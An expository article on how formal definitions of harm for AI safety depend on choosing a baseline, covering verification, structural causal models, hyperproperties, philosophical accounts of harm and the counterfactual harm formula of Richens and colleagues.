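# Baselines and counterfactuals in formal definitions of harm for AI safety

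## What a proof of "no harm" has to state

A formal definition of harm is a mathematical test of whether an action, such as one taken by an AI system, left someone worse off. Such definitions matter to AI safety because some researchers hope to prove that a system will not harm people, and to do that they must first define harm exactly. "Worse off" is a comparison, so most of these tests need a baseline, which is a state, action, policy or level of welfare to compare the outcome with. A doctor judging a treatment could compare the patient's condition afterwards with their condition before, the condition they would have reached untreated, or the condition a good colleague would have achieved. The same choice of baseline comes up in causal modelling, research on the side effects of AI systems, tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) and safety regulation.

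### Property, model, proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the typical process as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. A program called a verifier then determines whether the system has the property in that environment, and returns YES or NO. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools also provide a proof with a YES. Chip designers use these techniques routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes.

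A YES covers every run that the models allow, not just the runs that somebody tested, but it depends on those models. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), engineers write out the environment to make their assumptions about it explicit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

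*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) illustrates the procedure with an artificial insulin delivery system. The patient's body is the environment, the infusion device is the system, and the property is that the device keeps the patient's glucose in a proper range. If the verifier finds a possible failure, the designer changes the controller, perhaps by lowering the maximum dose. The property therefore affects both whether the device passes and how the designer changes it if it fails.

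Engineers can write the glucose property without the word "harm", as they can the requirement in Seshia and his co-authors' example that a self-driving car keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. In both cases, they have already translated their worry about injury into something measurable. This is harder for a system that can act in so many ways that no short list of measurable limits covers what could go wrong.

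### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this way of working to AI systems generally, including very capable ones. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components produce that guarantee:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment;
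- a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

They say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee has to be quantitative, either a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

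In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that picks the system's next action, possibly at random, from everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the probabilities. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a range that somebody has declared permissible. The definition has no separate term for a baseline, so whoever writes ψ has to either build one into it or define ψ without one.

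The framework accounts for possible errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%. The formula does not account for the possibility that ψ is the wrong specification.

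Their first example of a specification is a ban on every action that "may plausibly cause a human to be harmed". They write that formal definitions of harm and causation could turn this into a well-defined property, but concede that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. An appendix sketches one candidate definition of harm, which uses a "default" level of welfare. They add that a specification, unlike a typical reward function (the numerical score that many AI systems learn to maximise), may contain counterfactual queries, which ask what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives an example of such a specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Setting this limit already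 involves choosing a baseline. Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over the work of finding proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit.

### Structural causal models

A world model that gives only the probabilities of what follows each action can predict how patients of a certain type fare without treatment, but it may not determine how a particular patient who was treated would have fared without it. The standard tool for answering that counterfactual question is the structural causal model.

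In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), such a model has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent background factors, which are often unobserved. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. In a model without circular dependencies, the context and the equations together determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

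Take an automated infusion controller that treats a patient whose welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, stands at 0.6. Let U be the amount of welfare that the illness will take away over the next few hours. U is exogenous, and no instrument measures it. Let G be the amount that treatment gives back: 0 for no drug, 0.2 for the dose that the controller picks, and 0.4 for the treatment that a competent nurse would give. Final welfare W then has the equation

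W = 0.6 − U + G.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Normally the controller's program determines G. To model withholding the drug, one replaces that rule with G = 0. Everything that depends on G changes, while U stays the same.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Suppose the controller gives its dose and the patient ends at 0.5.

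1. Abduction: work back from what happened to the unobserved factors. Since 0.5 = 0.6 − U + 0.2, the illness must have taken away 0.3.
2. Action: intervene. Replace the controller's rule with G = 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the value of U from the first step. W = 0.6 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.3.

With the nurse's treatment in the second step, the third gives 0.7.

The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from a forecast. In a hypothetical ward, an illness lowers welfare by 0.3 for half the patients and by 0.5 for the other half. Withholding the drug from everybody would leave average welfare at 0.2, which is the right forecast for a patient we know nothing more about. For a patient who took the controller's dose and ended at 0.5, the right answer is 0.3, because the outcome reveals which half of the ward the patient belongs to, and U is the same in the real and hypothetical courses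 of events. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* warns that one generally cannot answer counterfactual questions without a fully specified model that includes the factors in U.

### One patient, four verdicts

In the infusion case, the patient's welfare was 0.6 at the start and 0.5 at the end. It would have been 0.3 had the controller done nothing and 0.7 under a competent nurse. Suppose the hospital treats any welfare below 0.4 as injury. An engineer who wants to prove that the controller did this patient no harm can use the verifier to check at least four different properties.

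| Outcome compared with | Property | Verifier's answer | Verdict on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | W is at least 0.6 | NO | Harm of 0.1 |
| Inaction | W is at least what no drug would have given (0.3) | YES | Benefit of 0.2 |
| Competent nurse | W is at least what the nurse would have achieved (0.7) | NO | Harm of 0.2 |
| Fixed threshold | W is at least 0.4 | YES | No harm |

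All four answers are correct. For the same equations and the same dose, the verifier can prove two of the properties and give counterexamples to the other two. The manufacturer could truthfully claim a proof that its controller did not harm the patient, while the patient's lawyer truthfully claimed a refutation. The word "harm" does not specify which of the four properties either of them means.

Choosing among the four answers requires a decision about which comparison counts. More data would not help, because the model already contains every fact that bears on them. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree, but vagueness is not the problem here because this patient isn't a borderline case.

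The properties also differ in what the world model must include. The verifier needs only the actual run to check the fixed threshold, and it needs the first reading as well to check against the starting state. The inaction property requires a second, hypothetical run and a decision about what "doing nothing" means for a machine already connected to a patient. The nurse property requires a model of a nurse, who may not be in the building. Since the framework requires the world model to cover everything relevant to the specification, the choice of baseline partly determines what the modellers have to build.

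The proof so far covers a single patient, but a useful guarantee has to cover many. Suppose the illness takes away an amount U between 0 and 0.6, and the controller gives everyone the same dose, so that W = 0.8 − U. The inaction property still gets a YES, because the drug adds 0.2 whatever U is. The nurse property fails for every patient. The starting-state property holds only for patients who lose 0.2 or less, so the answer for the whole population is NO. The threshold property held for the original patient but now fails for anyone who loses more than 0.4. The sickest patient ends at 0.2, which satisfies the inaction property but is a counterexample to the threshold property, although even the nurse would have achieved only 0.4.

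The designer's next step also depends on the property. A designer will revise the dosing rule after a NO against the nurse baseline, but has no reason to after a YES against the inaction baseline.

### The same problem in a real infusion system

Systems of this kind exist, at least in simulation. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) describes a formally verified safety system for a controller that infuses propofol, a common anaesthetic. Its specification combines a fixed threshold with a starting-state baseline. Drug concentration must stay between 0 and 10 milligrams per litre for every patient, while blood pressure may fall by no more than a set percentage from the patient's own baseline.

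Yousefi and colleagues tried limits of 30%, 40% and 50% on models of nine at-risk patients. Even when the controller knew each patient's response exactly, the two stricter limits kept some patients from reaching full anaesthesia. All nine reached it at 50%, and the team used that limit from then on. Next they dropped the assumption that the controller knows the patient's response, and required it to be safe for every model in the set at once. The guarantee held, but most of the patients never reached full anaesthesia. The team then discarded, during the operation, any model whose prediction missed the measured pressure by more than 17 percentage points, and all nine patients reached full anaesthesia again. All of this assumes that the patient's true response is somewhere in the set, which the team admits may not be realistic.

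The propofol proof accounts for what the controller does and does not know, but it does not show whether a 49% fall in blood pressure injures anyone. Alnajjar, Gasmalla and colleagues (2026), in *Severity, duration, and pattern of intraoperative hypotension and early postoperative cognitive decline*, studied 261 adults having surgery under general anaesthesia. They counted any fall of more than 20% from the patient's baseline as hypotension (low blood pressure), and more than 40% as severe. A patient whose pressure fell by 45% would therefore have severe hypotension by their definition, yet would count as safe under the proof.

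By the 20% rule, 93.1% of the 261 patients had hypotension, though none had it severely. Eight showed a measurable decline in mental function right after the operation, but meeting the 20% rule was not associated with that decline. Deeper and longer falls in blood pressure were associated with it, but all eight patients were among the oldest in the study, so age could account for the link. Alnajjar and colleagues report that the medical literature contains more than 140 definitions of hypotension during surgery. Depending on the definition, about 5% to 99% of the same patients count as having had it.

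Some of those definitions could not go into a verifier as they stand, because they do not specify when the baseline is measured. The review *Reported definitions of intraoperative hypotension in adults undergoing non-cardiac surgery* found 126 studies that measured the fall relative to a baseline, and 39 of them did not give the time of the baseline reading. Most of the other 87 used the pressure just before anaesthesia or surgery began, but some used a reading from the ward or from a clinic visit before admission, when the same patient's pressure may well have been different.

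## Harm as a fixed threshold and harm as a comparison

In the infusion example, the hospital's threshold of 0.4 is an absolute harm predicate, meaning a test that depends only on what happened. The other three properties are comparative harm predicates, which compare what happened with a baseline. Philosophers disagree about which kind captures what people mean by harm. Most comparative predicates are also harder to verify, because the verifier must consider two courses of events at once.

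### One run or two

Let a run t be the sequence of states that a system and its surroundings pass through, and let W(t) be the person's welfare at the end of it. The simplest absolute predicate fixes a number c:

t is harmful if W(t) < c.

A comparative predicate replaces c with the outcome of a second run, b(t), which depends on the first:

t is harmful if W(t) < W(b(t)).

Under the inaction baseline, b(t) is the run in which the same patient, with the same illness, gets no drug.

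Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call any set of runs a trace property. A system has the property if every one of its runs belongs to the set, so a single run outside the set shows that the system lacks it. "Welfare never falls below 0.4" is a trace property, and so is "the car never comes within two metres of an object". Both are also safety properties in the formal-methods sense, which means that any violation occurs after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. If a patient's welfare dips below 0.4 for a minute and then recovers, the run still violates the property.

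Verifiers have well-developed methods for such properties. One is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step, and rules out the bad states. For a car, the invariant might be that the gap ahead always exceeds the braking distance. If the controller brakes whenever the next step would break that condition, the car never hits the object ahead, and the verifier can prove this without tracing a complete journey. Another method, reachability analysis, computes all the states the system could enter, or a larger set containing them, and checks that none is bad.

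Noninterference, a security policy that Clarkson and Schneider discuss, does not fit this pattern. It requires that users with low clearance see exactly what they would have seen if all the commands of users with high clearance had been deleted. Nobody can tell whether a run complies from that run alone. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs, and a system has the hyperproperty if its full set of runs is one of those sets. The inaction baseline has nearly the same form as noninterference, since one deletes the AI system's commands and asks whether the patient would have been better off.

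Some comparisons need only one run. The starting-state baseline, for example, compares two moments of the same run, so it gives a trace property. But some absolute limits are hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a cap on a system's mean response time over all its executions, and a minimum for average welfare across all patients would be another. No finite set of observed runs can refute such a limit, because enough further good runs could still bring the average back within it.

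### What the second run costs a verifier

To state the inaction property, the engineer adds a switch to the model that turns the controller on or off. The property holds if, for every pair of runs with the same illness U, one with the controller on and one with it off, welfare is at least as high with the controller on. A counterexample is a pair of such runs in which welfare is lower with the controller on.

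Clarkson and Schneider call a property k-safety if k runs are always enough to refute it. They prove that a system has such a property exactly when k copies of the system, running side by side, have a corresponding ordinary safety property. An engineer can therefore verify the inaction property with existing tools, but the model to be checked is larger. If one copy has a million states, two copies have up to a trillion pairs. Adding the nurse as a further baseline would require a third copy.

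The memory needed to check a finite model also depends on how the property is worded. According to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, memory grows with the logarithm of the model's size when the property refers only to "all runs". If the property alternates once between "for all" and "there exists", memory can grow as a polynomial, and each further alternation adds an exponential.

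In the infusion case, the mixed wording would also be wrong. Suppose an engineer leaves U out and requires only that, for every treated run, some untreated run ends no better. U ranges from 0 to 0.6, so the sickest untreated patient ends at 0, the bottom of the scale. Every outcome then passes, including those of a controller that poisons people. Requiring the treated patient to do at least as well as in all untreated runs is too strict. The patient who ended at 0.5 would fail, because a patient with no illness would have stayed at 0.6 untreated. As with any counterfactual, U must be the same in both runs for the comparison to be about one patient.

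Designing a system to satisfy a hyperproperty is harder than checking whether a given system satisfies it. Finkbeiner reports that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system exists, though the problem becomes solvable if the designer limits the system's size in advance. Monitoring a system in use is also harder, because the monitor has to compare several runs. With the inaction baseline, one of those runs never takes place, so the monitor has to simulate the untreated patient, and any error in the simulation carries over into the comparison.

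### Bounding a harm that nobody has defined

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) leave open whether harm is defined by a fixed threshold or by comparison with a baseline. They treat harm as a binary event H and ask how to bound its probability when the true theory of the world is unknown. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to H. Their proposed guardrail would reject any action for which the bound exceeds some limit.

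The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on the data D. It ranks the theories by their updated probability and keeps a theory if that probability is at least a fraction α of the total for it and everything ranked above it. Call the surviving set S. For an action in context x, and with τ* as the true theory, the bound is

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories τ in S.

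The proof assumes that the data come from the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. When this holds and α is smaller than that product, the true theory always stays in S, so the most pessimistic theory in S predicts at least as much harm as the true one. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

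The result assumes that the set of theories is countable and includes the true theory with a prior above zero. The guardrail must also be able to calculate the updated probabilities, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the theory with the highest product of updated probability and predicted harm eventually suffices on its own. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for how much data this takes.

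Even where the bound holds, caution reduces reward. The team tested guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1, because the guardrail seldom intervened.

Harm in that experiment is an absolute predicate because it depends only on the payout. In the paper's example of an agent moving between states, harm likewise depends only on the state the agent reaches. But the mathematics allows any binary H, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately do not choose between published definitions of harm that use different baselines. They leave the process for supplying data about harm to future work, and they list translating a natural-language description of harm into H as another open problem.

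When H is comparative, both tasks include choosing a baseline, and updating on data will not determine which one to choose. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree on every observation, one in which H means that harm occurred and another in which H means that somebody recorded it. As long as the recording works, the ratio of the theories' probabilities stays at its prior value. The same must hold for two theories that differ only in the baseline.

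If both of those theories stay in S, the guardrail uses the more pessimistic one. Suppose one theory measures harm against inaction and the other against what the competent nurse would achieve, and the controller can give either its usual dose or nothing. Both options leave the patient below the nurse's 0.7, so the guardrail rejects both. The patient then gets no drug and ends at 0.3, the worse of the two available results.

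### The case for a non-comparative account

Some philosophers think harm does not depend on a comparison. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, imagines a lax policy on radioactive waste that will cause deformities and early deaths. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore who is born. Its future victims would not have existed without it, so it does not make them worse off. Harman holds that it still harms them, because an action harms a person if it causes pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. *Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) adds discomfort, disease and disability to the list. An absolute test would work for these victims, but a verifier with an inaction baseline would not, because they do not exist in the run without the policy.

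Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, starts from the observation that avoiding harm seems to matter more than providing a benefit of similar size, which is hard to explain on a comparative view. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of one person whose welfare drops from 422 units to 421 and another whose welfare rises from −5 to 0. On a comparative view, the first is harmed and the second receives a benefit, although the second was in far greater need. Shiffrin instead identifies harm with conditions that seriously conflict with a person's will or cut the person off from it.

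On Harman's account, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting them open, though the operation is permissible because leaving the appendix in would be worse. A system specified to avoid all harm in this sense could not perform the surgery. To permit it, the specification would have to weigh the harm of the cut against what would happen without it, and Harman's definition of harm leaves out that comparison.

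Harman also considers the objection that nothing can be bad for a person without being worse than something else. She answers with a fixed point of comparison, a life of normal length in a healthy bodily state, where "healthy" means normal for the species. A verifier could use this as a threshold, but somebody has to decide what is normal. Shiffrin objects that this standard does not explain why harm should be limited to defects of health.

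### Where thresholds go wrong

The main objection to non-comparative accounts is that they give wrong verdicts both above and below the threshold. *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015) describes a genius reduced to average intelligence by a brain injury. The genius is not badly off afterwards, but has plainly been harmed. Similarly, a controller that lowers a patient from 0.9 to 0.5 passes the hospital's test, because 0.5 is above 0.4. Richens and colleagues have proved a related result, that an agent pursuing an objective defined only on outcomes will do needless harm in some environments.

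Separate thresholds for health, money and other parts of life would count a billionaire's broken leg as harm, which a single threshold for overall welfare would miss. They would still miss the harm to the genius, whose intelligence remains acceptable. A personal threshold of 0.85 for the patient who began at 0.9 would catch the loss, but only because whoever set it looked at where the patient started. Shiffrin argues that deciding where to put a threshold reopens the question of what harm is.

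A fixed threshold can also count harm where there is none, if the patient is already below it. Rabenberg imagines a doctor who raises someone from 10 units below an acceptable level to 5 units below it. The doctor has only helped, but the threshold definition counts harm because the patient is still below the line. Similarly, if a patient arrives at 0.3, the property "welfare never falls below 0.4" is false before the controller does anything, so a verifier returns NO for every controller. The engineer could forbid only crossings from above the line to below it, but a controller could then take the patient from 0.3 to 0.1 without a violation. Forbidding any further fall would prevent this, but it would bring back the starting-state baseline.

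Rabenberg reports Harman's reply that such a doctor doesn't cause the bad state and only prevents a worse one. Rabenberg answers with a magician who replaces a torn-off arm with a new one that aches and falls asleep. The magician causes a new and imperfect condition but harms nobody. Rabenberg concludes that harm depends on something like how a state came about, which a test of the state alone cannot determine. If the specification depends on whether the controller caused the low reading, the verifier usually has to work out what the reading would otherwise have been.

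A threshold also gives the wrong result when the world is getting worse by itself. Suppose a drought will take a town's welfare to 0.1, and the best possible reservoir controller can hold it at 0.3. The controller fails a threshold of 0.4, so an operator who requires proof that it meets the threshold before switching it on leaves the town at 0.1. Limiting the probability of harm does not help, since harm is certain either way. Measuring the shortfall would rank the two outcomes correctly, but any fixed allowance for shortfall fails again in a worse drought. The candidate definition in the appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues combines a default level of welfare with a comparison to avoid this problem.

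### Limits on actions

All of these difficulties concern limits on outcomes, but an engineer can instead limit what the system does. Clarkson and Schneider's examples of trace properties include two such limits that are defined without reference to anyone's welfare: a ban on writing to the network after reading a file, and access control, which blocks any operation the requester has no right to perform.

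A specification might forbid a DNA synthesizer from making any sequence on a list of dangerous pathogens. The verifier needs a model of the machine and the matching rule, but no model of epidemics, measure of welfare or second run for comparison. The machine can also always comply by making nothing, whereas an outcome threshold can be crossed even if the system does nothing, as in the drought example. For a device with a narrow function and a few very dangerous outputs, this is probably the best kind of specification available.

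The people who drew up the synthesizer's list of banned pathogens still used a baseline. Suppose they included smallpox, which no longer circulates, and left out a common cold virus, which anybody can catch. Part of their reason would be that printing smallpox gives an attacker something otherwise almost impossible to get, whereas printing the cold virus adds next to nothing. That reasoning compares the world with the synthesizer to the world without it. An infusion pump's maximum dose also comes from a comparison if doctors set it by comparing patients who received more of the drug with patients who received less.

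If the list is fixed in advance, the people who write it make the comparison once for a whole class of cases, so the verifier doesn't have to. This makes the proof much easier, but the proof covers only what they foresaw. A dangerous sequence missing from the list will pass, and so may a set of harmless-looking fragments that a buyer joins together elsewhere. The list can also go out of date while the proof stays valid. If smallpox began to circulate again, the machine would still not print it, even for a laboratory that needed it to develop a vaccine.

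## Harm measured against a default action

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall had it not taken place, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. People usually judge whether a drug harmed someone in the same way, by asking how that person would have fared without it. Joel Feinberg gave a version of the account in *Harm to Others* (1984), and Richens, Beard and Thompson describe it in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) as the most widely accepted definition of harm.

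Measuring harm against a default action works in the cases where a fixed threshold fails. Under this account, the genius's brain injury counts as a harm, and the doctor whose patient improves but stays below the acceptable level has not harmed the patient.

We still have to define "otherwise". Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states the account in terms of the closest possible world in which the event does not occur, roughly the one that differs least from ours. That world may not be the one we want to compare against. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case where the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would have sprayed both if he hadn't sprayed just one. The closest world without the actual attack is worse for Batman, so on this account he is not harmed, even though the Joker could have left him alone.

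### Bradley's case for giving up the notion

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) answers five objections to the account. One is that the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting them. Another is that it implies many harms where there is only one.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley grants that the account has virtues but thinks it fails. He considers two problems very serious: preemption, in which a second cause would have done the same damage anyway, and the difficulty of distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit. Since no rival account has won general acceptance either, he concludes that the notion of harm is itself defective. He calls it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions.

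Other philosophers have kept looking for a definition. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts both a loss of well-being compared with before and the presence of ill-being as harm, which roughly combines a starting-state baseline with a threshold. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) defends the standard account against Norcross. By contrast with Unruh, Norcross holds, according to Eggleston, that an act can lead to a worse world than one alternative and a better world than another, but that no act really harms.

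An engineer could accept Norcross's view with little loss, because the property "welfare is at least what it would have been with no drug" and its proof stay the same whether or not anyone calls a violation harm.

### The formula

Richens and colleagues keep the word "harm" but require anyone using their definition to specify the comparison. They measure harm against a default action, written ā, such as giving no treatment, rather than against whatever would have happened otherwise. In the tear gas case, if the chosen default is "leave Batman alone", the attack counts as harm.

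For an action a, taken in context x and followed by outcome y, they define the harm as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, W(ā, x, y*) − W(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced.

- The context x covers relevant facts that the action cannot influence, such as the patient's medical history.
- W is the person's welfare. Richens and colleagues call it utility and base it on that person's own preferences.
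- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened. Calculating it takes the three steps of abduction, action and prediction, so it requires a structural causal model.
- The last factor is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default. If they would have been worse off, the factor is 0.

Benefit, b, has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. For the infusion patient who ended at 0.5, abduction determines the unobserved illness exactly, so only one y* has nonzero probability. As before, the result is a benefit of 0.2 if the default is no drug and a harm of 0.2 if the default is the nurse's treatment.

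All this concerns a case whose outcome is known. To judge an action in advance, one averages h over the outcomes that the action might have, which gives the expected harm E[h | a]. Richens and colleagues then prove that

E[W | a] − E[W | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

The average gain from an action over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In any single case, either the benefit or the harm is 0, so the benefit minus the harm equals the difference in welfare between the action and the default. Averaging over all cases gives this result.

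An agent that maximises expected welfare is therefore indifferent to harm as such. It will accept one more unit of expected harm in exchange for one more unit of expected benefit, even when one person is harmed and another benefits.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half of the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, though 80% of patients survive with either treatment.

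In the harm calculation, each patient has three hidden traits, which are independent of one another. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they would survive untreated. Treatment 1 does not work on 40% of patients, and 20% are fatally allergic to treatment 2.

A patient on treatment 1 dies only if they are neither robust nor responsive to it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies if they have the allergy, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments therefore save 80%. The difference appears when one asks how each patient would have fared untreated:

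| Per 100 patients | Survive either way | Survive only if treated | Survive only if untreated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and no treatment is the default, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies on the treatment and would have survived without it. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because every robust patient survives. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the probability that a patient is both robust and allergic. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

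The 0.1 depends on robustness and allergy being independent, which survival rates alone cannot confirm.

To make an agent share the doctors' preference, Richens and colleagues replace welfare with a harm-penalised utility,

V = W − λh,

where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Putting this together with the previous equation gives

E[V | a] = E[W | ā] + E[b | a] − (1 + λ) E[h | a],

so one unit of expected harm now needs 1 + λ units of expected benefit to make up for it. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, and any positive λ puts it second.

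### The dose study

Richens and colleagues tried the penalty on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at a given daily dose. They defined welfare as the improvement in symptoms and the default as a dose of zero.

With no harm penalty, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With the penalty λ set to 100, it is 17.3 mg. The researchers consider such a large λ appropriate because doctors expect a treatment's benefits to be many times greater than its harms. Near the best dose, small gains in effect come with a steep rise in harm. One lower dose halves the expected harm while reducing the effect by 0.2%, and another, somewhat below 17.3 mg, reduces the harm by 90% and the effect by 2%.

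Those percentages apply to a very small quantity. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why even a λ of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg. Welfare in the model also depends only on symptoms, so a patient whose symptoms improve counts as unharmed even if side effects make them ill. The study shows that the calculation is feasible for a realistic model and that two nearly equal doses can differ greatly in harm as defined, but it is poor evidence about how much aripiprazole anyone should take.

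### Caution about risk is not the same thing

Richens and colleagues test whether making an agent cautious can produce the same behaviour without counterfactuals. In their example, an imaginary investor, Alice, has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

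An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. It enlarges the investment when the penalty's weight is below about 0.003 and cancels it when the weight is higher. It never makes the clever trade at any weight. The trade does not change the variance, and the assistant penalizes the market's ups and downs as if its own action had caused them. Cancelling removes them, but it leaves Alice with less money whenever the market would have returned more than $80. Measured against the default, the expected harm of cancelling is about $51.

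The clever trade has an expected harm of 0, because Alice ends up $10 ahead in every state of the market. A harm-averse assistant therefore chooses it if λ is above about 12. Below that, the assistant is still harm-averse in the formal sense, but it multiplies the investment by 20, a gamble most clients would refuse, because the expected gain of $1,900 outweighs the penalty.

### Why no objective based on outcomes will do

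The risk-averse assistant is an example of what Richens and colleagues call a factual objective. Such an objective depends on the action, the context and the outcome, but not on what would have happened under another action. All standard machine learning algorithms use objectives of this kind. Their main theorem is that every factual objective leads to needless harm after some change in the environment.

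An action is needlessly, or "strictly", harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected welfare with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if an agent could maximise it there and still take a strictly harmful action. The harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when λ is above 0, because switching to the less harmful action would always raise the score.

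The two treatments show how the proof works. Suppose the hospital described above is hospital A, and hospital B has the same survival rates, 50% untreated and 80% on either treatment. But in hospital B, everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have survived untreated, while treatment 2 kills only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. The expected harm is now 0.2 for treatment 1 and 0 for treatment 2.

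A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both hospitals, because the outcomes have the same probabilities. If designers train the agent on feedback from doctors at hospital A, so that it scores a death on treatment 2 as worse than a death on treatment 1, it will also choose treatment 1 at hospital B, where that is the harmful choice. An objective that favours treatment 2 leads to the harmful choice at hospital A, and one that scores the treatments equally permits the harmful choice at both. Retraining the agent at hospital B does not help if the objective stays the same.

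The theorem assumes that welfare depends on outcomes to some degree. Among the default action and at least two others, each action's best possible result must be better than every other action's worst. This assumption would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated, but it holds in most decisions worth automating.

The theorem establishes that a bad environment exists, but not how likely the agent is to encounter one or how large the harm would be. The harm-penalised agent also avoids this problem only because Richens and colleagues assume that it knows the causal model. If it knew only the survival rates, it could not tell hospital A from hospital B either.

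### Who chooses the default

Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default action ā. They treat the choice as part of the question and leave it to whoever is asking. Someone studying a medicine's effects on people will compare it with a placebo, while someone investigating negligence will compare the doctor's decision with standard clinical practice.

Suppose the guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. The harm is 0 if the default is no treatment, because that is what the doctor did. If the default is treatment 1, the harm is 0.6, the probability that treatment 1 would have saved a patient who died without it. Richens and colleagues think people have the second comparison in mind when they ask about a doctor who neglected a duty.

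Beckers and colleagues object that on this definition the default action can never harm anyone. In their example, a doctor prescribes a medication and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They say the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, even if prescribing the drug was the right decision. But the obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did. The actual and hypothetical runs are then identical, so both W(ā, x, y*) − W(a, x, y) and the harm are 0.

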